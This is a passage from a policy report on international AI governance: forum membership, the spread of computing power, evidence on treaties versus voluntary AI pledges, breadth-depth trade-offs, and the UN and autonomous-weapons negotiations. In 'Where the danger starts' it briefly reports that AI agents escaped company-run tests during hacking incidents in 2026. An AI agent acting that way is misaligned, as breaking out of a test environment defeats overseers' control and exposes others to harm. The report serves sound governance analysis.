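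The choice of sample limits what both figures show. One of the seven initiatives was the G7's own, so no country outside the G7 could have been in all of them. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024, so the 118 countries were missing from groups outside the UN but had not been shut out of every international discussion of AI.

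The count is different for the two newest lists. The list of New Delhi Declaration endorsers from India's Ministry of External Affairs does not include 103 UN members, and the list of WAICO members does not include 156. Nineteen countries are on both lists, including China, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. Eighty-five countries, home to about one in six people worldwide, are on neither. Besides Nigeria, they include the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Türkiye, Thailand and Argentina. In Africa, 34 of the 54 countries are on neither list.

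These numbers are lower than those of 2024, but the two sets are only roughly comparable. Türkiye and Argentina, for example, belong to the G20, so they cannot have been among the 118. The reasons for absence have also changed. A country could not simply decide to join the G7, but the New Delhi list stayed open after the summit, and WAICO says any state can become a member. A government missing from both lists may object to the texts, or it may have no official working on the subject.

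The UN body counted the countries that had signed each text. That method does not work for the Global Dialogue, which has produced nothing to sign. Every UN member has the right to attend the Dialogue, but only 163 countries sent delegations to Geneva.

### Where the models and the computing power are

The UN's Scientific Panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, as Tanner and colleagues report. The two countries also produced 88% of the notable AI models that the Panel counted for 2025. Their share of frontier models is probably higher, because "notable" is a broader category than "frontier".

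A forum's share of this computing power can differ greatly from its share of the world's population. The G7 represents a tenth of the world's people but at least three-quarters of the computing power. WAICO's members have four times as many people as the G7, but they would have no more than a quarter of the computing power even if they owned every large machine outside the United States. A forum of all the UN members except the United States and China would represent nearly 80% of humanity and about a tenth of the computing power.

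The New Delhi summit and the Global Dialogue included most countries as well as the two leading AI powers, although neither has set a rule for developers. A forum can therefore invite both the countries that build frontier AI and those that live with its effects, but governments have to choose between the two groups when they decide whose agreement to wait for.

A rule on training would also need the countries with smaller developers, such as France and Canada, and those that may host American companies' data centres, such as Norway and the United Arab Emirates. Otherwise a company facing strict rules at home could move a training run to one of these countries. The total would still be only perhaps ten or fifteen governments, while a rule on how people may use the finished models would need nearly all 193.

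### A seat is not the same as influence

Countries that joined the New Delhi Declaration late could not change its wording. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), many had hoped the summit would give middle powers a credible way to shape AI, and some left with mixed feelings.

South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from a Geneva think tank run by developing countries, still treats the New Delhi summit as an advance. It argues that the many recent high-level meetings had sidelined many developing countries' priorities, and that the first such summit in the global South put them at the centre. Hosting gave India the opportunity to do this, but the improvement for other developing countries depended on India's choices.

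Under WAICO's founding agreement, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. SESEC notes that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance, and leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or the spread of Chinese-led standards. Iran's proposal for an ethics department is an early sign that countries other than China can put forward ideas. Tehran Times reported an Iranian official as saying that some members had received the proposal well. A better test is whether a member can get something adopted that China opposes, and no such case has come up yet.

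Ten of WAICO's first 29 signatories were African, and three more African countries followed. This weakens the criticism, made by some experts whom Tanner and colleagues brought together in July, that few African countries had joined. Those experts also dismissed WAICO as being for show.

Time is the scarcest resource at the Global Dialogue. If the two days allowed twelve hours of speeches and governments gave half of that to companies, researchers and civil society, each of the 163 delegations would have a little over two minutes, enough to state a position but not to answer anyone else's. A country's influence then depends mostly on what it does before the meeting, which favors countries with foreign ministries large enough to send officials to every consultation.

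Written submissions partly make up for this. The six months of consultations before Geneva drew more than 1,500 of them. Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the Indian research organisation Digital Futures Lab, report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that over half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. They credit the co-chairs with asking participants how the Dialogue should work and whether it would add anything to existing meetings, but found it unclear how far the answers would affect the outcome.

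Aneja and Gupta also argue that putting officials, executives and activists in one room does not remove differences in power between them. They want regular regional meetings with the money and authority to shape the Dialogue's priorities, instead of single consultations that feed into a central event. Participants from the region would also spend less to reach a meeting in Nairobi or Jakarta. However, the meetings would need funding, and the Dialogue already relies on donors.

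### Companies and civil society

Thirty-two civil society groups, among them Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and Research ICT Africa, wrote to the Dialogue's co-chairs on 16 April 2026. Their letter, Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked for at least half of the time in the sessions to go to participants from outside government, in a format that lets them and governments respond to each other directly. The groups also wanted:

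- a civil society liaison to work with the co-chairs, including on the summary
- background documents at least seven working days before each consultation
- help with visas, travel costs and internet access
- a public account of how the organisers had dealt with each contribution

Most of these requests are about preparation rather than the right to attend. A small group in Dhaka may be invited to a consultation but can contribute little if it receives a document the day before, in a language few of its staff read. The groups also asked organisers to consider visa rules when choosing a venue. The next Dialogue is in New York, so many participants will need American visas.

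In Geneva, participants from outside government had their own plenary after the thematic sessions. Most other forums offer them less, but a plenary held afterwards does not let them reply to a minister during the debate on safety.

WAICO appears more closed. SESEC says its Council can grant observer status to states and intergovernmental organisations, but doesn't mention companies or campaign groups. The Council of Europe admitted civil society observers to the committee that negotiated its convention, but in early 2023 it moved the drafting to a group of states that excluded them. The US–China talks have no formal role for anyone outside the two governments, although UA.News reported that Elon Musk, who controls the AI developer xAI, was expected to travel to Shenzhen with President Trump.

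Companies have better access to leaders than civil society does, as the G7 lunch at Evian showed. Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all attended in New Delhi (The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026)). In July the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members. According to Tanner and colleagues, they include heads of state and government, among them Nigeria's, as well as the heads of UN agencies and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. The commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline.

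It makes sense to invite the companies because they know what their unreleased models can do and would have to carry out any rule on testing. But that knowledge gives them influence even without a seat, and civil society has no comparable way to be heard outside the meeting. Giving both groups the same number of seats would therefore still favour the companies.

Aneja and Gupta criticize speakers in Geneva and the Scientific Panel for acknowledging harms and the concentration of power but seldom saying which companies or governments were responsible. They also regret that the United States took little or no part in the Dialogue.

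### Where the danger starts

Whether seats in a forum should go to the countries where AI is developed or the countries where it is used depends largely on who could have prevented the harm. In the hacking incidents of 2026, AI agents got out of tests run by a handful of companies, which could have prevented the harm by isolating the tests. If most serious harm is of this kind, an agreement among the few governments with authority over such companies would prevent most of it. Adding a hundred countries would make the agreement fairer but would prevent little additional harm.

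Fraud with a downloaded open-weight model is different because neither the US nor the Chinese government can shut the model down. Kenyan police, banks and phone companies can still act against a fraudster in Mombasa. In cases like this, the countries where people use AI have both the authority to act and much of the information.

Governments could test which pattern is more common with a shared register of incidents. For each serious case, it would need to record who built the model, whether the developer could still withdraw it, and who had the last easy opportunity to prevent the harm. If most cases resulted from decisions that five or six companies made before release, that would support a small forum, provided it included both the United States and China. If most involved downloaded models or careless use, the case for including nearly every country would be much stronger. The register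 would have to weigh cases by severity, because the number of small frauds is a poor guide to the risk of an epidemic.

A register is least useful for disasters that haven't happened yet. For those, governments would have to rely on repeated tests of what models can do as the technology spreads. Controlling a few companies might be enough for a time if only the newest closed models could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. But if anyone could download a model with the same ability a year later, an attack could begin in any country, and a forum without that country's government would have nobody there to call on.

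## Does legal force change what states and companies do?

Governments that write rules for frontier AI have to decide whether to make them legally binding. Supporters of a treaty expect legal duties to outlast elections and to hold when competition gets fierce. Supporters of codes and declarations think governments can get most of the benefit without years of negotiation. Evidence on the first claim comes from decades of research on treaties, and evidence on the second comes from about three years of experience with AI pledges.

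### Why governments choose hard or soft law

Political scientists rate how "hard" an agreement is on three scales:

- Obligation: whether the agreement legally binds the parties
- Precision: how exactly it sets out what they must do
- Delegation: how much power it gives a court or other independent body to interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes

Fully hard law is legally binding, precise, and overseen by an outside body, but an agreement can be strong on one of these and weak on another. The Council of Europe's AI convention creates legal obligations for its parties, but it lets them decide which tests are appropriate and has no inspectors. The Seoul commitments have no legal force, yet they are more precise about what a developer should do when a model reaches a danger threshold.

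A government mainly wants binding law when it needs to trust someone else's promise. Breaking a treaty usually has worse consequences for a state than breaking a declaration, since other states may bring legal claims, retaliate or hesitate to sign the next treaty with it. Suppose two governments would each delay a dangerous model if they were sure the other would do the same. If both promised this in a treaty, each would have more reason to delay first, because the other would have more to lose by breaking its promise.

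Soft law is quicker to negotiate and easier to revise as the technology changes, and it leaves governments more freedom to act. Legal force may even deter some of the governments most likely to take it seriously. *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design* (Böhmelt and Butkutė, 2017) argues that democratic leaders suffer politically at home when they break a binding environmental agreement, so they may be less willing to join one.

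### Promises that states would have kept anyway

States generally keep the treaties they join. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted this in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, but doubted that it proved much about legal force, because states often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. If Andorra ratified a ban on training dangerous models, for example, it would comply fully without changing anything it does.

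States that join a treaty differ from those that stay out, so a difference in their later conduct may come from their reasons for joining rather than from the treaty. Researchers call this a selection problem. A dispute about the International Monetary Fund (IMF) shows how hard it is to separate a treaty's effect from those reasons. Under Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement, members can promise not to restrict payments for ordinary transactions such as imports. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that this promise did restrain governments. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, took account of the conditions that led governments to make the promise and concluded that the promise itself added little.

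Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract states already inclined to comply and also restrain them. They compared governments that had made the treaty commitment with similar ones that had not, and their estimates came close to Simmons's original figures. Whether the treaty appeared to constrain states depended largely on the statistical method.

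Long-term trends can also mislead. Several studies found that human rights improved after countries ratified human rights treaties, but *Treaties and Human Rights* (Chilton and Posner, 2018) argues that the improvement may have begun before ratification. If torture had already been declining in a country for ten years before it ratified a treaty, a further decline afterwards is weak evidence that the treaty caused it.

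### What 224 studies found about treaties

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence. The team searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine their results statistically, co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Because the studies measured very different outcomes, the team converted the results to Z-statistics, which show how far a result is from what chance alone would be expected to produce.

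Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. Some effects were the opposite of those intended. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, identifies the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child as the treaty with the most harmful effects, including more child labour. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which did not deal with children, was associated with less child labour.

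The team also compared four features of the treaties outside trade and finance: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. A treaty has enforcement if a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific consequence, such as a financial penalty or expulsion. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

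The selection problem may affect the result on enforcement, since governments that accept penalties are probably already more serious about a treaty's aim. The result on children's rights is less reliable because every UN member except the United States has ratified that convention, leaving researchers almost no non-members to compare with members. Treaties that prevent rare disasters are also hard to evaluate statistically because there are so few events to count, a problem that matters especially for frontier AI. The synthesis therefore gives good reason to doubt that legal form is enough, but much weaker reason to think that security treaties are useless.

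It found the largest effects in studies that measured a treaty's impact from signing, much smaller effects in studies of ratification, and none in studies of entry into force, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, which Hoffman wrote. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves change how governments behave. Governments may also sign once they have already started to change. Either way, the step that makes a treaty binding seems to add little, so the Council of Europe convention may have little further effect when it enters into force.

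Soft law doesn't do well either when it depends on goodwill alone. In 2010 the World Health Organization's members adopted a voluntary code on recruiting health workers abroad, partly to protect poor countries that were short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports the views of well-informed people in four high-income countries, eleven months after adoption and again after four years. Both times, most knew of no significant policy or regulatory change resulting directly from the code.

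Trade treaties probably work better than human rights treaties because countries can easily retaliate against a breach. If one country raises a tariff, its partner can raise one too, and exporters on both sides complain to their governments. Other countries have no such simple way to respond when a government mistreats its own citizens. An AI agreement could resemble either kind. If countries received chips or access to models in return for following common safety rules, the supplier could stop supplying a country that broke them. A promise to test models carefully in one's own laboratories is closer to a human rights promise, because other governments might never find out about a breach.

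### What the scores for AI pledges count

The main studies of AI pledges cannot show how much the pledges changed companies' behavior, because they have no measure of what each company would have done without a pledge. They score what outsiders can see, mostly published documents.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. It divides eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and awards a point for each if the company's own public material showed, by the end of 2024, that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

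Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, although a company with excellent security might have good reasons not to describe it. Some high scores are just as hard to interpret. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies whose models produce no images or sound received full marks. All 16 got the point for reporting what their models can do, but such reports also help companies advertise their models.

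The selection problem also applies here. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%, though both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

The simplest measure of compliance with the Seoul commitments is whether each of the 20 signatories published a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 that had done so by December 2025 and six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

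The publication dates are some evidence that the pledge made a difference. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one days before the Seoul summit. The other nine frameworks came afterwards, several in the two weeks before the deadline, the Paris summit. Without the pledge, at least some of those companies would probably have published later or never.

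One assessment found most of the published frameworks weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best provision from each of its competitors would have scored 54%.

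The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so a low score doesn't mean that a company broke its Seoul promise. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, a non-profit, and disclose that it helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which ranked third. Their most useful finding is that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" even for decisions as serious as pausing development. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. This vagueness makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company kept its word.

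These scores also rate written frameworks, which companies do not always follow. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and test results.

Companies can also rewrite their promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of the frameworks and checked whether companies' own accounts disclosed each material change. For 64% of the changes, the account did not identify what had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if a general mention of the subject counts as disclosure. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. On the stricter test, companies failed to disclose 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

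One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding for Zhu, who then reviewed a third of the entries individually. No second person coded them independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, especially because Anthropic is one of the companies in the sample. But the difference between weakenings and strengthenings appeared in seven of the eight pairs of versions where Zhu could test it.

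The reports under the G7's Hiroshima code provide even less evidence of changed conduct. The main finding of OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), which covers submissions from 20 organisations, is that many of them described increasingly sophisticated ways of finding and reducing risks, such as adversarial testing. But the organisations volunteered to report and described their own practices. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, adds that participants found the exercise useful for internal coordination. That is plausible, because a company's lawyers, engineers and security staff may have to agree on an answer before submitting it.

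The best-known scores for governments come from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which checks whether members keep the promises their leaders make at summits. The group's *G7 France* gives an average of 94% for the 2024 commitments on digital technology, AI and quantum computing, and 83% for six commitments from 2025, as of December that year. These scores use a different scale from the companies' 53%, so the much higher percentages are not directly comparable. The group scores each member from −1 to +1 and converts the result to a percentage, so a zero, given for partial compliance or work in progress, becomes 50%.

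The G7 promises may also be easier to keep. The AI commitment assessed in the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) was about AI in the workplace, which a labour ministry can act on without confronting a frontier developer. The 2025 scores cover only a small sample, since the leaders made 70 commitments on AI and related technologies that year (Scott, *G7 France*).

None of these measures shows what happens inside a laboratory when a safety test threatens to delay a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that outsiders have little evidence because most frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and no standard external audit exists.

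### From a voluntary promise to a statute

A voluntary text can also gain influence when legislators make part of it compulsory. The promise to have a safety framework has moved furthest toward being compulsory. It now appears in the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI and in SB 53, a 2025 Californian law on frontier AI.

| Question | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
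|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework? | Companies that signed | Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models that signed the code | Large frontier developers |
| Who gets to see it? | The public, apart from sensitive details | The EU's AI Office | The public |
| What happens after a change? | The company explains it publicly | The company sends the AI Office the update | The company publishes a material change and its reasons within 30 days |
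| Who sets the danger thresholds? | The company | The company | The company |
| What is the maximum penalty? | None | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. Signing the code gives them a recognised way to show that they are doing so. Developers that decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must demonstrate compliance another way. These duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine developers from August 2026. The later postponement of the rules for high-risk systems concerned a different part of the Act. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and in September Zhu described both the EU and California as already imposing duties on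 developers that revise their frameworks.

The link between voluntary practice and law is well documented in California. In SB 53's findings, legislators wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks", but that reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. The passage, reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of safety rules, credits the companies and does not mention the Seoul summit. The summit may still have helped indirectly, because a practice that had spread from three companies to twelve was easier to present as an industry standard.

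The evidence for the EU is weaker. Like the Seoul commitments, the code calls for companies to define levels of risk and plan what to do when a model reaches them. Article 56 of the AI Act also required the AI Office to take account of international approaches when it organised the drafting. Some influence is therefore likely, but the drafters could have taken the same ideas directly from the companies' frameworks.

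The law has also influenced companies. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which promises a list of changes, with reasons, within 30 days of any material update. Zhu found that the wording follows the Californian statute almost exactly, which is clear evidence that legal force changed what a company wrote. However, Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's older, voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive. A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less in the document the law covers.

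California requires companies to give reasons for a revision and the EU requires the updated text, but neither requires a list of every changed commitment. A company could write one paragraph saying it had "simplified" its framework without saying which tests it had removed. Publishing a marked-up copy would solve this with little effort. Anthropic has done so for each revision of its voluntary policy since version 2.2. When Zhu checked the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes. Under the stricter test, readers who relied only on the company's summaries would have missed two of them.

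It is also uncertain whether the penalties will deter anyone. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, while California's $1 million penalty per violation would be 0.002% of revenue. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

### Penalties need someone who can find the breach

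Outside trade and finance, enforcement has the best record of any treaty feature, but a penalty is useless if nobody can prove a violation. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons before its own staff use it, then skips the test because a competitor is about to release something better. Outsiders would see nothing unusual. For a penalty to matter, the promise must be specific enough to tell when it has been broken, and an independent party must be able to inspect the test records.

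Even careful readers can disagree about whether a company has met a vaguely worded commitment. Two members of Wang's team separately judged whether each company had met each indicator, and they initially agreed in 76% of cases. Ambiguity in the White House commitments was a major cause of the disagreements. A judge asked to fine a company over the same wording would face the same problem. Governments could fix this without a treaty by specifying the test, the deadline and the evidence that a company must produce.

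Reporting gives inspectors something to check, but seems to achieve little alone. Hoffman and colleagues found no benefit from transparency or oversight mechanisms in treaties outside trade and finance. This finding is discouraging for the Hiroshima reports and the Council of Europe convention, which both rely on participants' accounts of themselves. It is less relevant to inspectors who can run their own tests, since many treaty oversight bodies mainly read what governments send them. An institute with early access to a model could learn more in a week than a committee could from years of reports, even if that access came from a voluntary agreement.

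Domestic law can combine these features more easily than a treaty. California's attorney general can sue a developer, and the European Commission can demand documents from a company and fine it. No international body could do the same to the United States or China unless that country had agreed to it. A treaty on frontier AI would therefore probably change companies' conduct mainly by getting its parties to pass and enforce such laws at home.

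## Does wider membership make agreements weaker and slower?

Many people expect that each additional state will make it harder for governments to agree on common rules for frontier AI. Political scientists call the number of members an agreement's breadth, and the degree to which it changes their conduct its depth. If more breadth means less depth, a forum of 193 states will produce weaker rules than a forum of seven.

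Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made the best-known case that wider membership weakens agreements in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). In their model, states vote on one level of a policy, such as how much each may pollute a shared sea. Suppose eleven states line up from cleanest to dirtiest. If all of them join and a simple majority decides, the sixth state's preferred level wins because that state is in the middle. If only the five cleanest join, the third state's level wins, so the limit on members is stricter. They concluded that large agreements tend to end up requiring more of their members if they start small. The G7 followed that order with its Hiroshima code, which it finished before inviting other governments to support it.

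Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replied that this result depends on every member having to accept the same level of obligation. If obligations can differ, a reluctant state can join with a light one, and the others have no reason to relax theirs. Doing so would not help attract the reluctant state, which wants to pollute more itself but gains nothing from its neighbours' pollution.

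### An example with five states

Suppose five states are negotiating safety tests for frontier models. On a scale from 0 (no tests) to 10, the strictest rules they would accept are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. Assume that each state's limit does not depend on what the others do, and that a state outside the agreement has no rule.

If all five states must agree on one rule, the strictest they can adopt is a 2, because the most reluctant state would refuse a 3. The three strictest states can agree on a 6 if they meet alone. If duties can differ, all five can join and each can accept duties up to its own limit.

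The best agreement depends on where companies build the models. The table shows the average strictness of the rules covering 100 models. In the middle column, companies build 20 models in each state. In the last column, they build 80 in the most reluctant state and five in each of the others.

| Agreement | Models spread evenly | 80 models in the most reluctant state |
|---|---|---|
| All five states, one rule (2) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
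| The three strictest states, one rule (6) | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| All five states, each at its own limit | 5.8 | 2.95 |

The club of three does better than the full group when the models are spread evenly. In the last column, the club's rule covers only 15 of the 100 models, so a weak rule for everyone does better. If the most reluctant state built every model, the club's rule would cover none.

A smaller group does not solve this problem if it includes the reluctant state. That state and the strictest one, negotiating alone, would still get a 2. Changing the voting rule can help more than removing members, since all five states would get a 6 if three votes were enough. But a state that loses a vote on a treaty can refuse to sign it. If the two most reluctant states refused, the other three would again form a club.

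### Where different duties help

Gilligan's own example shows what a group can lose by excluding its worst polluter. Four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five reduces the total to about 2.2, even though the fifth state cuts its emissions by only a third. If the other four leave it out, the total is about 3.5. The four also cut less, emitting about 1.5 units together instead of 0.8, because the fifth state offers them nothing in return for deeper cuts.

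However, the fifth state would be better off outside the treaty, because it could keep polluting while the others cut back. Gilligan removes this temptation by assuming that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts it, which real treaties rarely require. For frontier AI, a state would be tempted to stay out and keep training models while competitors in other countries wait for test results.

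The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows how governments can reduce this temptation. According to Gilligan, its members accounted for 82% of world consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals when it took effect in 1989. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties created a fund to help them pay for substitutes. China and India then joined. These concessions widened membership without relaxing rich countries' duties, and every UN member now belongs to the protocol.

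AI is harder than pollution in one respect. Pollution adds up, so a cut anywhere helps, but a single careless AI developer might be enough to cause an epidemic. An average strictness of 5.8 would offer little protection if the dangerous model came from the state that had accepted a 2. Companies could also move their training to that state. Letting members accept different duties therefore suits deadlines and financial contributions better than minimum safeguards for the most dangerous models. Gilligan also expects the trade-off to remain where members must adopt one policy, as the countries that share the euro did.

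Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, argue that separate bilateral deals can be tailored to each state's costs but multiply the expense of negotiating. If every pair of UN members made its own deal on AI, there would be 18,528 deals.

Other researchers also doubt that there is one general trade-off. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) consider the idea too simple because depth has several dimensions. For example, an agreement can be specific but have no penalties, so there may be no single answer to whether it is "deep". In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that the trade-off exists in a group's first trade agreement, when a large membership wants too many different things, but they expect none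 in follow-up agreements. If that holds for AI, where most agreements are first attempts, it is a reason to start with few members.

### How governments rewrote resolution 79/325

The drafts of resolution 79/325, which created the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, show how negotiations among 193 governments changed one AI text. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations and published the first version, called the zero draft, on 19 March 2025. At least four revisions followed before the General Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August.

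The plan for what governments would produce after the Dialogue changed in every version.

| Version (2025) | What governments or co-chairs would produce |
|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | A co-chairs' summary |
| Revision 1, 15 May | A declaration for the General Assembly to adopt |
| Revision 2, 4 June | A chapter on AI in the review of the Global Digital Compact |
| Revision 3 | A resolution on AI governance, adopted before that review |
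| Revision 4, 17 July | A negotiated declaration that companies and other groups could also endorse |
| Adopted text, 26 August | "Common understandings", reached through consultations |

The plan became stronger after the zero draft, then weaker before adoption. The adopted version is softer than revisions 1, 3 and 4 because it replaces negotiations with consultations and does not mention a declaration. It still goes further than the zero draft, which did not ask governments to agree on a text.

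Governments weakened the institutions more clearly. The first revision included a "Plenary on AI", a new body under the General Assembly that would have met twice a year, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The Plenary would also have elected half of the committee that chose the Panel's members. The second revision dropped the Plenary and no longer named the UN agencies that would provide staff, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The zero draft had also called for a session for heads of state and government and a first Dialogue in September 2025. Governments held only a launch event that month, and the first Dialogue did not take place until July 2026.

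Other parts became stronger or broader. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* only encouraged candidates for the Panel to disclose conflicts of interest, but the third restored the zero draft's requirement that they do so. The third revision also made donations public, added open-source AI to the Dialogue's subjects, and expanded the phrase "capacity gaps" into a passage about access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing. It limited the Panel to two members of any nationality, and the fourth revision limited it to two from any institution instead. The General Assembly adopted both limits.

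The scope narrowed in two ways. The second revision made the Panel's annual report "non-prescriptive". The drafters also excluded military AI step by step:

1. In the second revision they mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Global Digital Compact.
2. In the third they wrote that the resolution itself "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes.
3. In the United Nations' fourth revision they extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the General Assembly kept that wording.

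The Compact itself already covered only non-military matters, so the negotiators were partly spelling out an existing limit.

The drafts show what changed but not who asked for the changes. They are consistent with the idea that wide membership weakens texts, but they would look much the same if a few powerful governments had insisted on the changes. Some of the pressure for a weaker text came from outside government. In its comments on the zero draft, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business federation, supported non-binding outcomes so that the Dialogue would not be drawn into negotiations over wording. It also wanted the Panel to summarise existing research instead of doing its own.

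### What the wider membership asked for

Adding states can also change what an agreement covers. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in the more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting in July 2026, according to IT-Online. Most other groups put safety first. Transparency, human oversight and AI's social and economic effects also ranked high. More than 500 submissions included a request for the process to continue after July.

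These rankings do not measure how strict a safety rule governments would accept. A health ministry without enough computers may rank training first and still want foreign developers to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons. The published results also group all governments together, so they do not show whether those with frontier developers had different priorities from the rest.

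*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compares statements that delegations made in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for human-centred AI based on international human rights law. Statements by Türkiye, Japan, the Group of 77 and China, and a group of countries interested in AI capacity-building did not mention human rights. The scholars concluded that governments are divided over whether AI governance needs a global approach based on human rights.

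Silence on human rights may be weak evidence for that conclusion. Japan led the G7 when the group drew up the Hiroshima principles, which ask developers to respect human rights. The General Assembly also adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, and human rights are one of the Dialogue's subjects. Uruguay's case is more revealing because it raised human rights when it spoke for itself, but the joint statement by the Group of 77, to which it belongs, left them out. Some members may have objected, or the group may have preferred to use its speaking time on development.

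The scholars found more common ground on access to AI technology and the ability to govern its use, and thought this theme could produce actual commitments. A bargain like the Montreal Protocol's could also build on it, offering countries access to AI in return for accepting common safety rules. Having members with different priorities would make such an agreement stronger. So far, the countries that own most of the computing power have not offered such a bargain at the UN.

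### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

The UN talks on autonomous weapons are the strongest example of a slow forum. These weapons use sensors to select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The parties decided in 2013 to begin discussions and agreed to start drafting rules thirteen years later, in November 2026.

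Even then they did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Most states wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop". Government experts now have two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to finish a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

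The convention's parties decide by consensus. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners blamed years of stalemate largely on states that used this rule to block progress. Their view is supported by a vote in the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026, a month before the conference. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The committee has more members than the convention, but it could pass the resolution because it decides by vote, while the convention's parties had to find wording that the United States and Russia would accept.

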